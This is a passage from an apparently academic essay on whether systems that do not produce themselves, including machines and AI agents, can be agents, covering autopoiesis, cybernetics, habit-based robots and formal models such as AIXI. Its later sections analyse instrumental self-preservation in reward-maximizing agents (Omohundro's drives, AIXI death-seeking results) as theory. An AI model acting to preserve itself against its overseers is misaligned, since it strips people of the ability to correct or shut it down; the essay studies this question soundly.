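Barandiaran and colleagues offer a looser reading, on which an action may maintain a habit, the coherence of someone's behaviour or their psychological stability, rather than their body. Each cigarette helps maintain the smoker's habit, and a hunger striker may preserve her identity as a protester while harming her health. This reading covers many human cases that we would get wrong if we considered only bodily survival. But a habit can maintain itself without making any cells, so the more the argument relies on habits, the less it supports the conclusion that agents have to produce themselves.

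The opposite problem comes from systems that depend on what they do but seem to have no norms. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, give the example of a candle flame. The flame combines with oxygen in the air but not with argon, and it needs the oxygen to stay alight, yet nobody thinks that it values oxygen.

The flame example weakens the reason for believing that a norm requires a system to depend on its own activity. If such dependence does not make oxygen good for the flame, it is unclear why it should make sugar good for a bacterium. The example does not refute the claim, because the claim is only that such dependence is necessary for a norm, not that it is sufficient.

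### Maturana's denial and Di Paolo's reply

The original theory of autopoiesis did not attribute purposes to living systems. As Villalobos and Ward summarize it, Maturana's approach treats them as natural phenomena like any other: they do not choose what to do, and nothing is good or bad for them. Enactivists, who built on Varela's work, take the opposing view and see the beginnings of mind in every living thing. Varela himself came to accept intrinsic purpose in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber.

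The dispute is partly about self-determination. The enactivist philosopher Evan Thompson contrasts a living cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. For Maturana, the structure of any system determines what happens in it. Pressing a button on a tape recorder only triggers a change, and the recorder's structure determines what that change is. In that sense a tape recorder is as self-determined as a cell, so self-determination cannot be what makes a cell an agent.

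The dispute is also about what, if anything, directs an animal's behaviour towards something in the world. An animal's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves, so the two form a loop that runs through the environment. An observer can say that the loop starts with a sensation and ends with a movement, or the reverse. Villalobos and Ward compare it with a circle, which has no beginning and does not point anywhere. They conclude that the loop cannot direct behaviour by itself, though they leave open that some other feature of living things might.

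Thompson's example of such a feature is that sucrose is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. This is true, but oxygen has a similar relation to a flame, so usefulness to a process cannot be enough either.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, accepts that autopoiesis is incomplete because its all-or-nothing definition separates life from death but does not make some of the states in which a system survives better than others. A merely autopoietic cell could persist in a stable environment but could not adapt when conditions changed.

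Di Paolo's remedy is to add adaptivity. A system can survive only within certain limits. When an adaptive system gets close enough to a limit, it distinguishes changes that carry it towards the limit from changes that carry it away, and counteracts the harmful ones before they destroy it.

Horibe and Suzuki describe how bacteria, which normally swim towards sugars and amino acids, reverse and swim away when these reach concentrations that upset the balance of water or acidity inside the cell. Conditions can therefore become worse for a bacterium while it is still alive, and its behaviour changes accordingly.

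Adaptivity also helps with the complaint about circles, because it gives an action a beginning and an end. According to Di Paolo, an action begins when the system senses a harmful trend and activates its adaptive response. It ends when the trend has turned and the response switches off.

This answers the flame example well, because a flame cannot detect that its wax is running low. A follower of Maturana could still insist that only an observer describes the trend as harmful. But humans are self-producing systems too, so the same reasoning would imply that a person who runs from a fire has no purpose in running, which few people would accept.

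### From self-maintenance to self-production

Di Paolo's reply makes norms more plausible but exposes a gap in the last step. Adaptivity means detecting and correcting a harmful trend, which is different from making one's own parts. A robot vacuum cleaner that monitors its battery and returns to its charger does something similar without making any of its parts. Di Paolo adds adaptivity to autopoiesis rather than replacing it, but the argument still needs a reason why self-maintenance without self-production would not be enough.

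Even an assembly robot's continued existence depends partly on what it does, since its owner will scrap it if it welds badly enough. Defenders of the view that only self-producing systems act can fairly answer that the robot does not regulate its welding in response to that threat. This answer doesn't work for a robot vacuum cleaner, which responds to its own falling charge.

The best reason for thinking that an agent has to produce itself is that a system made of durable parts does not seem to be at risk in the way an organism is. When a robot's battery runs flat, the robot stops operating but still exists, and it can start again on a fresh charge after a year in a cupboard. When a growing bacterium runs out of energy for good, its membrane and enzymes break down, and no supply of sugar will bring it back. This is Jonas's contrast between the organism and the stone.

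The contrast is less sharp for bacteria that form spores, which can last for years with almost no metabolism and revive when food returns. A spore persists much as the robot in the cupboard does, and nobody concludes that the bacterium it becomes cannot act.

A machine can also be precarious without making its parts. Suppose a robot modifies its own control program as it learns, and stores the only copy in memory that goes blank when the power fails. If it lets its battery run flat, the hardware survives, but the organization that controlled it is lost. That organization lasts only as long as the robot keeps itself charged, even though outside firms made every component. The theory of autopoiesis counts a bacterium that has just died as gone because its organization has gone, although its molecules are still there. By the same standard the robot is gone too, even though a defender could reply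 that the robot is the hardware, which is still there.

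## How could a system act without producing itself?

The robot that keeps its only program in volatile memory makes none of its parts, but it still has an organization it can lose. Several accounts of agency don't require even that. They define action by how a system steers towards a goal, by how much of the steering happens inside the system, or by the beliefs and intentions behind the action. On these definitions, it doesn't matter who makes or repairs the system's parts. But if actions can succeed or fail, people who hold such an account still have to explain where the standard of success comes from.

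### Purpose as feedback

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave the classic account of this kind in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell got there. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system reduces the gap between the current and intended states of affairs.

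Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They argue that not all machines behave purposefully. Designers build a roulette wheel so that it heads for no particular result. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully, because signals from the target control its course.

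Suppose the torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's propellers, with a microphone on each side. When the sound is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left. The error $e$ is the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship, and each correction turns the torpedo by $k$ times that angle:

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

If $k$ is 0.5, an error of 20 degrees shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If the ship swerves, the error grows and the same rule reduces it again, so nobody has to predict the swerve. If $k$ is 2.5, every correction overshoots. An error of 20 degrees to one side becomes 30 degrees to the other, then 45 degrees on the first side, and the torpedo misses.

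Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this runaway swing in a machine that chases a moving light. They compare it with what happens in patients with a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. The machine and the patient fail in the same way, which is some evidence that one analysis can cover both.

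On this account, the norm is whatever state makes the error zero, and engineers chose that state for the torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because they study how an object's output relates to its input and leave its inner organization aside. When they call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", they mean only that reaching a goal is part of how it runs, which is not true of a gun. Jonas objected that a torpedo merely serves a purpose, and he was asking whose purpose it was. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds the 1943 paper's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose unclear and traces the confusion to earlier behaviourist psychology.

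Feedback from a goal doesn't seem necessary for purpose either. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for feedback about the frog's movements to correct the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues class this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they have just written that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. A man who searches his flat for keys he left at the office gets no signals from the keys. Something in the man must determine what he is looking for, which is a reason to look inside the system.

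### Control from inside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea also start from goal-directed behaviour, which they recognize by two signs. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. A dung beetle shows both when it carries a ball of dung away from a pile where other beetles might steal it. It keeps its course over stones and through grass, guided by polarized light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles got lost.

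Babcock and McShea conclude that a goal-directed thing is directed by a larger field that surrounds it, as the light surrounds the beetle. By this test, even a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, since gravity directs it to the bottom. But the rock lacks agency, which they define as a system's control of itself. They say one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second, so someone who throws dice causes the result but does not control it.

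They illustrate the difference with two swimmers. A current drags one away from the beach, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. In the second swimmer, a large pattern of brain activity directs smaller motor centres, which direct the muscles. That whole chain lies inside her, so swimming away is something she does, whereas the drift happens to the first swimmer. The more such layers a system has, and the more of them run in parallel, the more agency it can have. A beetle has more agency than a bacterium, and a person has more than a beetle.

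A system need not be alive to meet this definition. Babcock and McShea attribute some agency to hurricanes, because the rotating mass of air directs parts of the storm, namely the eye and the wall of cloud around it. A self-driving car would presumably qualify more easily, since its planning software controls its steering, which controls its wheels.

Babcock and McShea's account, however, supplies hardly any norm. When a bacterium swims up a food gradient, they say the gradient partly controls it. They attribute more agency to a bacterium outside any gradient, which tumbles aimlessly and eventually starves, because everything that directs it is internal. They accept that agency loses some of its normative content on this view, and they regard that as a virtue. Agency becomes like body size, in that an organism can have too much of it. Because an agent in this sense need not be trying to do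 anything, the theory is better as a measure of independence than as an explanation of action.

The theory also depends on where a system's boundary lies. A drone with its own navigation software has more agency than one that a pilot flies from the ground. But if the pilot and the drone count as one system, the control is internal. Babcock and McShea accept that agency becomes fuzzy wherever the boundaries of individuals are fuzzy, as in an ant colony. The problem is worse for machines, because people usually decide where a machine ends.

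### Identifying agents by their behaviour

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda derives the norm from the goal. His example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had turned left or run straight on, the cheetah would have done the same. Given the goal and the circumstances, some movements are appropriate and others are mistakes, whatever happens in the cheetah's nerves and muscles.

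Fulda argues that this relation between a goal and its means differs from causation. The nerve signals that caused a left turn explain why it happened at all. The goal explains why the cheetah turned left rather than right, and what it would have done if a rock had blocked the way.

Fulda uses this point to compare two ways of fitting agency into a scientific picture of the world. The constitutive approach, which includes Moreno and Mossio's organizational account, defines agency by how a system's parts maintain one another, and derives the system's norms from the conditions of its existence. Fulda grants that this locates agents among physical things, but he thinks it gets goals wrong. An animal that lunges at an insect and misses has failed, yet it goes on living. A defender can correctly answer that hunting in general keeps the animal alive, but this lunge failed because it missed the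 insect, and it would have failed even if the animal had already eaten enough.

The dynamical approach, which owes much to the philosopher Denis Walsh, defines agency by a pattern of behaviour. An agent has goals, a repertoire of possible responses, and affordances, which are the features of its situation that help or hinder it. Glucose, for example, is an affordance for a bacterium that can feed on it, but not for a stone. Given its affordances, an agent selects the response its goal requires. These terms define one another, so the definition is circular. It also does not mention what agents are made of.

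Fulda defends the circularity by comparing agency with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but physicists can use terms such as density and pressure to describe how all three flow without mentioning molecules. They can then explain how the molecules produce the resistance. Fulda proposes to study agency in the same way, first identifying agents through their behaviour and then looking for the physical organization that produces that behaviour. For living things, the organization he has in mind is closure, in which a system's constraints maintain one another.

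This seems to allow machines to be agents. If closure relates to agency as honey's molecules relate to its viscosity, closure is one way to make an agent, and there could be others. Fulda nevertheless excludes guided missiles and thermostats, because their goals come from a designer. But a missile chasing an aircraft turns left when the aircraft does, much like the cheetah. We cannot tell from the missile's behaviour who chose its target, so Fulda's first stage could not exclude it, and the exclusion has to rest on where the goal came from.

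### Goals, beliefs and intentions

Philosophers of action mostly begin with people rather than cells. On the view that Donald Davidson made standard in the 1960s, people act when their desires and beliefs lead them, in the right way, to do something. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. She also alerts a burglar outside, but not intentionally, because she doesn't know he is there.

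The norm comes from the content of the desire. The woman succeeds if the light comes on, whether or not the light is good for her. This account covers the man looking for his keys, since he can want to find them wherever they are. It also covers the smoker and the hunger striker, whose aims conflict with their bodily needs. The origin of the desire doesn't matter either, so someone who wants a car because of an advertisement still acts when he buys it.

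Whether a machine can act then depends on whether it can have beliefs and desires, or something close enough. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's permissive approach, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Ball's example is a pigeon and a cannonball dropped from a tower. We can predict the cannonball's path from Newton's laws, but to predict the pigeon's we have to assume it does not want to hit the ground.

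The same method works for a chess program. Almost nobody could predict its next move from the currents in the computer's circuits, but a strong player can often predict it by assuming the program is trying to win. As Ball points out, Dennett's method leaves open whether the goals are real. It may therefore show only that it is useful to talk of goals, which a critic of machine agency can accept.

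Some people require more of an agent, such as deliberate intention or even consciousness. Ball reports that biologists rarely require this today. If agency did require it, a bacterium would not act, even though it produces itself, but a machine that really had intentions might. Tying agency to self-production gives the opposite result. The disagreement may be partly verbal, since Fulda treats biological agency as a theoretical concept that need not match the everyday psychological one. A bacterium could then be an agent only in the biological sense, and a machine only in the psychological sense.

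A system's history might still affect what its beliefs are about. Davidson imagined that lightning turned a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. He denied that the copy would have thoughts, because it had never encountered the things that its words seemed to refer to. But a system can encounter things in the world without producing itself, as a robot does when it spends a year bumping into chairs.

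### Habits that maintain themselves

On an intermediate view, an agent has to keep something going, but that something can be a pattern of behaviour. The enactivist book chapter *Sensorimotor agency* points out that animals with rich sensory lives do many things that have little to do with survival. It proposes that such an animal is a single agent because of a network of sensorimotor schemes, which are regular ways of moving and sensing. Each scheme is precarious, but the schemes stabilize one another.

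The simplest case is a habit. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, describe a habit as a pattern of sensing and moving that becomes more likely each time it occurs. They compare it with a path across grass. People walk where the grass is already thin, which stops it from growing back.

Egbert and Barandiaran turned this idea into a controller for a simulated robot, which they call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional sensorimotor space, in which each point combines a sensor reading with a motor state. As the robot moves about, its state traces a path through this space. The controller records the path as a series of nodes:

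$$N = \langle \mathbf{p}, \mathbf{v}, w \rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a past state of the robot, $\mathbf{v}$ is the speed and direction in which the state was changing then, and $w$ is a weight that helps determine how strongly the node affects later behaviour. When the robot returns to a state near $\mathbf{p}$, the controller changes the motor much as it changed before. The more often and recently the robot has followed a path, the more likely it is to follow it again.

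Suppose the robot happens to roll towards a lamp, back away when the reading gets high, and roll forward again when the reading drops. Each round strengthens the nodes that produce the next one. If someone takes the lamp away, the robot can no longer complete the loop, and the habit weakens without repetition. Unlike many earlier models of habit, the controller has no separate reward signal and no list of correct responses. Egbert and Barandiaran found that under certain conditions the robot formed self-maintaining patterns that involved the controller, the body and the surroundings together.

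The robot's senses affect which habits can form. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, a later study of self-maintaining habits in simulated robots, habits formed with vision resembled one another more than they resembled habits formed with hearing.

The three conditions of minimal agency (individuality, asymmetry and normativity) can apply to a pattern of activity in such a robot, rather than to the robot's body. The pattern has a claim to individuality because the nodes steer the robot along the path and the path renews the nodes. It drives the motors, so it affects how the robot interacts with its surroundings. It also lasts or fades under certain conditions, which could serve as a norm. Later simulations with the same kind of controller partly support this. Particular structures in them arguably qualified as autonomous individuals, and could adapt to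 environmental changes in ways that helped them persist.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the adaptation works. Some bacteria steer by sensors that respond to a chemical whether or not the cell can use it. In other cases, steering depends on how well the cell's metabolism is running, so the behaviour responds to the process it maintains. The case that a habit has its own norm would be stronger if the robot changed course because the habit was weakening than if the habit merely happened to include a response that suited the new conditions.

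Enactivists treat habits as a source of norms. According to *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, people prefer the habitual way of doing something even when another would work equally well, and acting on that preference preserves the habit. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, compare the role of a habit in behaviour with that of the autopoietic cell in biology. The comparison is limited because a habit renews the conditions for its own performance but does not make sensors, motors or memory. By the definitions used here, it maintains itself without producing itself, so a habit-based agent in a factory-built robot would be allopoietic.

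One difficulty comes from Egbert and Barandiaran's own comparison of their controller with a river basin, which channels the water and is shaped by it. Nobody thinks a river fails when it changes course. Like the candle flame, the river suggests that a pattern can maintain itself without having a norm, so the case for agency depends heavily on the evidence of adaptation. Another difficulty is that what is good for a habit may be bad for the robot, which could circle its lamp until the battery ran flat. A network of habits is a more plausible agent, because a habit that stopped the robot would also end the others. Some enactivists would still deny that the network is a genuine agent, because they think an agent needs a living body and has to feel how things are going for it.

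### Is a thermostat an agent?

A thermostat connected to a heater meets the feedback definition of purpose. It also shows persistence, because it brings the room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window, and plasticity, because it reaches that temperature from many starting points. An account that counts a thermostat as an agent seems too permissive.

Babcock and McShea can reply that agency comes in degrees. A thermostat has one sensor that controls one switch, so by their measure it would have very little agency, but still some. But counting layers of control may measure the wrong thing, since it would give a high score to a chemical plant with ten nested controllers that all follow fixed rules. They partly allow for this by saying that a deep hierarchy makes a high degree of agency possible but doesn't guarantee it.

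The other reply is to demand more flexible behaviour. Ball thinks agents are distinguished by relatively open-ended behaviour, informed by learning and the capacity to innovate. Fulda's idea of a repertoire gives a more modest test. When an irritant persists, the single-celled *Stentor roeseli* switches between several ways of avoiding it, in a non-random order. A thermostat whose heater breaks keeps calling for heat because it has no other response. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish levels of purposeful behaviour. An amoeba follows a source to its current position, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

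Any such test does a poor job of separating organisms from machines. If an agent has to predict or learn, an amoeba may fail, while a thermostat that records when a household gets up and starts heating half an hour earlier does both in a small way. This is a problem for those who use flexibility to exclude machines, but not for those who think allopoietic systems can act. Ball does not rely on flexibility alone. He also says that programming a robot gives it only "pseudo-agency", because the designer imposes the goal.

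### Whose goal is it?

Nahas makes the same point more generally, arguing that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. A knife is for cutting only because people want to cut things. Since the purposes of artifacts depend on agents, comparing an agent with an artifact cannot explain what an agent is. For Nahas, agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life, and all of an organism's activities across its life cycle contribute to that pursuit.

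The objection to Jaeger applies here too, since organisms also get goals from outside. The biologist Ernst Mayr attributed their goal-directedness to a genetic program, which natural selection shaped over many generations. Upbringing gives people further goals, such as finishing school or keeping a family shop open.

Evolution has no goals, so when a bacterium swims towards sugar, there is nobody else whose goal this could be, whereas a robot has an engineer with goals. But the fact that a designer has a goal does not show that the thing designed lacks it. Shepherds bred the sheepdog's ancestors for herding, trained the dog and profit from its work, and the dog still herds the sheep. Both the shepherd and the dog can aim to get the flock into the pen.

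Ball or Nahas could answer that the dog was already an agent, and that the shepherd only redirected it. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. The dog now differs from a robot because of whatever made it an agent beforehand, and the origin of its herding no longer matters.

The goals of a designer and a machine can also differ. A submarine's crew wants to sink an enemy ship, while its torpedo steers for the loudest propeller. If that propeller is the submarine's own, the torpedo turns back towards the submarine. The engineers' choices explain why it steers by sound, but none of the crew's goals explains the turn. Rosenblueth and Wiener later described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and they asked what difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was driving. It may make very little difference if the question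 is only what the car will do when the man jumps aside.

The argument removes one reason for denying that designed things act, but leaves open whether a given machine pursues anything. Diverging from its owner's wishes does not make the torpedo an agent, since a thermostat can do the same when a lamp warms its sensor and the room stays cold. The simulated robot is a stronger candidate for agency. Egbert and Barandiaran wrote the rule by which repetition strengthens a path, but the robot's habits also depended on what it had done before and in what surroundings.

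## Do formal definitions of an agent require self-maintenance?

Most mathematical definitions of an agent take a goal as given and describe what it means to pursue that goal well. None of the main definitions requires self-production, and most do not require self-maintenance either. However, a system with almost any goal may have a reason to keep itself working, so a machine can maintain itself even if survival is not part of its goal.

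### A reward maximizer that looks after itself

The simplest definition comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. At each step the agent picks an action, then receives an observation and a reward $r$. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, $\pi$, and the value of a policy in an environment $\mu$ is the total reward it can expect:

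$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\,\right]$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An ideal agent follows the policy with the highest value. The policy is a mathematical function and cannot wear out, so if the agent has a body that can break, the description of the environment has to include that.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel and delivers one parcel an hour. After each hour it breaks down for good with probability 0.1. If later rewards count in full, its expected total is

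$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{0.1} = 10 \text{ parcels.}$$

Suppose the robot spends every fifth hour on upkeep, which cuts the risk of breakdown to 0.02 after each hour. Its expected working life rises from 10 hours to 50, and it spends about four fifths of that time delivering, so it delivers about 40 parcels on average. A reward maximizer given these numbers will choose upkeep, although an hour of upkeep earns no reward.

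Instrumental self-preservation means keeping oneself going because it serves some other goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, including resources and their own preservation. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the reason for self-preservation is that an agent is less able to maximize its utility function, the measure of how well it is doing, if its environment damages or destroys it.

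The reason for upkeep depends on the details of the goal, however. Suppose that the company immediately replaces a broken robot with an identical one, at no cost, and that the objective counts parcels from any robot. Over 100 hours, robots that skip upkeep deliver a total of 100 parcels, while robots that do upkeep deliver only 80. Upkeep then no longer serves the goal, although each robot is as fragile as before. It would serve the goal again if a replacement took more than about three hours to arrive, because waiting would then reduce deliveries more than upkeep does, or if the objective counted only the parcels that this particular robot delivers.

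Omohundro's argument requires the system to have a goal whose future success depends on that system rather than on something that could take its place. It doesn't require the system to produce itself, or even to have survival as a goal.

### AIXI and its missing body

The parcel robot knows its own breakdown rate. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts without knowing anything specific about its environment. It considers every environment that a program can at least approximate, and gives simpler ones more weight:

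$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here $\nu$ is a possible environment, and $\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ is the probability that it produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. A percept consists of an observation and a reward. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so one that needs 10 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20. AIXI then looks ahead to step $m$ and picks the best action:

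$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

AIXI considers each action, each percept that might follow, the best next action in each case, and so on to the end. No computer could do this exactly, but AIXI is a common theoretical standard for an ideal learner.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They report that it is commonly compared to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such agents with embedded ones, which are smaller than their environment and made of similar parts. The parcel robot is embedded, since rain can get into its motor.

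AIXI cannot represent itself as a thing in the world, because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among those the first one considers, so the usual proofs that it will learn do not apply.

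People sometimes conclude that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction. This is too strong, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In some of AIXI's hypotheses, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1, because the program that describes the environment may never produce another percept. Martin and his co-authors interpret the shortfall as a chance of death:

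$$L_\nu = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)$$

If the probabilities of what the agent sees next add up to 0.9, there is a 0.1 chance that it sees nothing more and never acts again. A value-maximizing agent provably treats that outcome exactly like entering a state where its reward is 0 forever.

The other rewards then determine whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and never receives negative rewards avoids immediate, certain death if it has a worthwhile alternative. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks death.

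Suppose the parcel robot's rewards are all reduced by 2 while it works, so that a parcel gives −1, an hour of upkeep gives −2 and a broken robot still gets 0. Its expected total is now about −60 with upkeep and −10 without it, and it does best by wrecking itself before the first delivery. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change which behavior is best, because the constant is subtracted equally often whatever the agent does, but here it is subtracted more often the longer the robot lasts. Self-preservation in this example is therefore a side effect of where zero was set on the reward scale.

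Martin and colleagues also prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death on the path it is following falls towards zero, whatever the true risk is. Suppose a robot starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that it cannot break and that it breaks with probability 0.1 each hour. After 20 hours without breaking, the probability it assigns to the second hypothesis has dropped to about 11%. A robot that did break would no longer be there to correct the estimate. AIXI may still assign a high risk of death to actions it hasn't tried. But death in this model is only the end of input, not the failure of any particular piece of matter.

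Several variants of AIXI try to put the agent into its world:

- *Joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, predicts its own actions by the same kind of laws as its percepts. They prove that it can fail to learn even an environment that simply copies each action back as a percept. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and they do not know whether the agent itself would ever choose such a sequence.
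- *Reflective AIXI* can consider environments that contain agents like itself. It still has unlimited computing power, so it has no hardware that could run short.
- *Space-time embedded intelligence*, from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, makes the agent, in its most extreme form, a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The environment can finally overwrite the agent.

Wyeth and Hutter partly fixed joint AIXI's problem by rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaled version can learn any deterministic environment, even against an adversary. But rescaling also removes the shortfall that represented death, so death would have to be represented by a special percept instead.

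Orseau and Ring's model comes closest to giving the agent a body, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. Embedding an agent in its world also doesn't require the agent to produce itself, because another part of the universe could have written the bits that make up the agent.

### Goal or mechanism?

A reward maximizer is an agent by construction, because someone wrote down its goal. An observer who meets an unfamiliar system has to work in the other direction, from behaviour to goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Daniel Dennett's idea that we can usefully treat some things as rational agents into a calculation. They compare two families of hypotheses. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent picks outputs that serve a goal. If both families start with equal odds, then

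$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the goal-seeking hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the corresponding figure for the devices. Each average gives more weight to hypotheses that were more plausible beforehand, such as simpler ones.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move is determined by the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Under the goal-seeking hypotheses, the triangle takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with some rate of error. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation strongly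 favoured a device, since a short rule such as "turn right at a wall" accounts for all its movements. Both sets of hypotheses predicted random movement badly, but the device hypotheses did slightly better, giving a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, so they leave out its body. The triangle has no battery, and nothing in the grid can damage it. Leaving out the body could affect how the method classifies the parcel robot, which goes to the workshop every five hours. If the observer's model leaves out wear, each trip looks like a mistake. If the model includes wear, the trips are part of the best plan and count as evidence of a goal. Under this method, self-maintenance can therefore count as a means to something else, but a system can score as an agent without it.

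### What if actions had different effects?

The calculation considers only what a system actually does, which can be misleading. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may look as if it is trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against Orseau's approach, and defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

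Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it goes left. Now someone moves the cheese so that $q$ is 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it switches to going left, it is responding to the consequences of its choice. The same goes for a change in the ice that makes it slip more often than not.

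Kenton and colleagues also have a test for what an agent values for its own sake. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, so it might value its position for its own sake or only as a means of getting cheese. To find out which, one can give it the same amount of cheese wherever it stands. If it then stops adapting to the ice, it valued its position only as a means.

This test makes the idea of instrumental self-preservation precise. The parcel robot adapts its schedule to facts about wear, and it might do so because it values its own working order or only because wear affects the number of parcels. With instant replacement, the number of parcels no longer depends on the robot's working order. If the robot then ignores news that upkeep has become more or less effective, its working order was only a means to parcels.

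Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't mention bodies, but it sometimes counts the process that created a system as part of the agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They say much the same about most reinforcement learning policies, which are fixed once training ends and so generally don't adapt, although the training process does.

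The test does not separate self-producing systems from other-producing ones. A bacterium that steers by a chemical signal rather than by its own metabolic state would presumably keep swimming towards the chemical even after the chemical stopped being food. The individual bacterium would therefore fail the test, as the thermostat does, although its lineage might adapt over many generations. A factory-made robot that recalculates its schedule when conditions change would pass.

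### Does agency depend on the frame?

Kenton's method can misclassify a means as a goal because it classifies variables relative to the others in the model. If a model leaves out the agent's real goal but includes something that leads directly to it, the method labels that thing as the goal. A modeller who recorded the parcel robot's upkeep and working order but not its parcels would wrongly conclude that the robot values working order for its own sake, and so has a basic drive to survive.

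Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize from such cases. They argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior choices about what to count. They adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each involves such a choice:

- *Boundary:* a person who uses a stick to feel the way may or may not include the stick. In a learning program, one could draw the line around the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
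- *Source of action:* whether a system causes its own actions depends on which causal variables the model contains, as Kenton and colleagues found.
- *Goal:* one can describe any system as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all, so some further principle has to distinguish meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
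- *Adaptivity:* a fixed policy produces different outputs for different inputs, which may look adaptive, but it always gives the same response to the same input, which may not.

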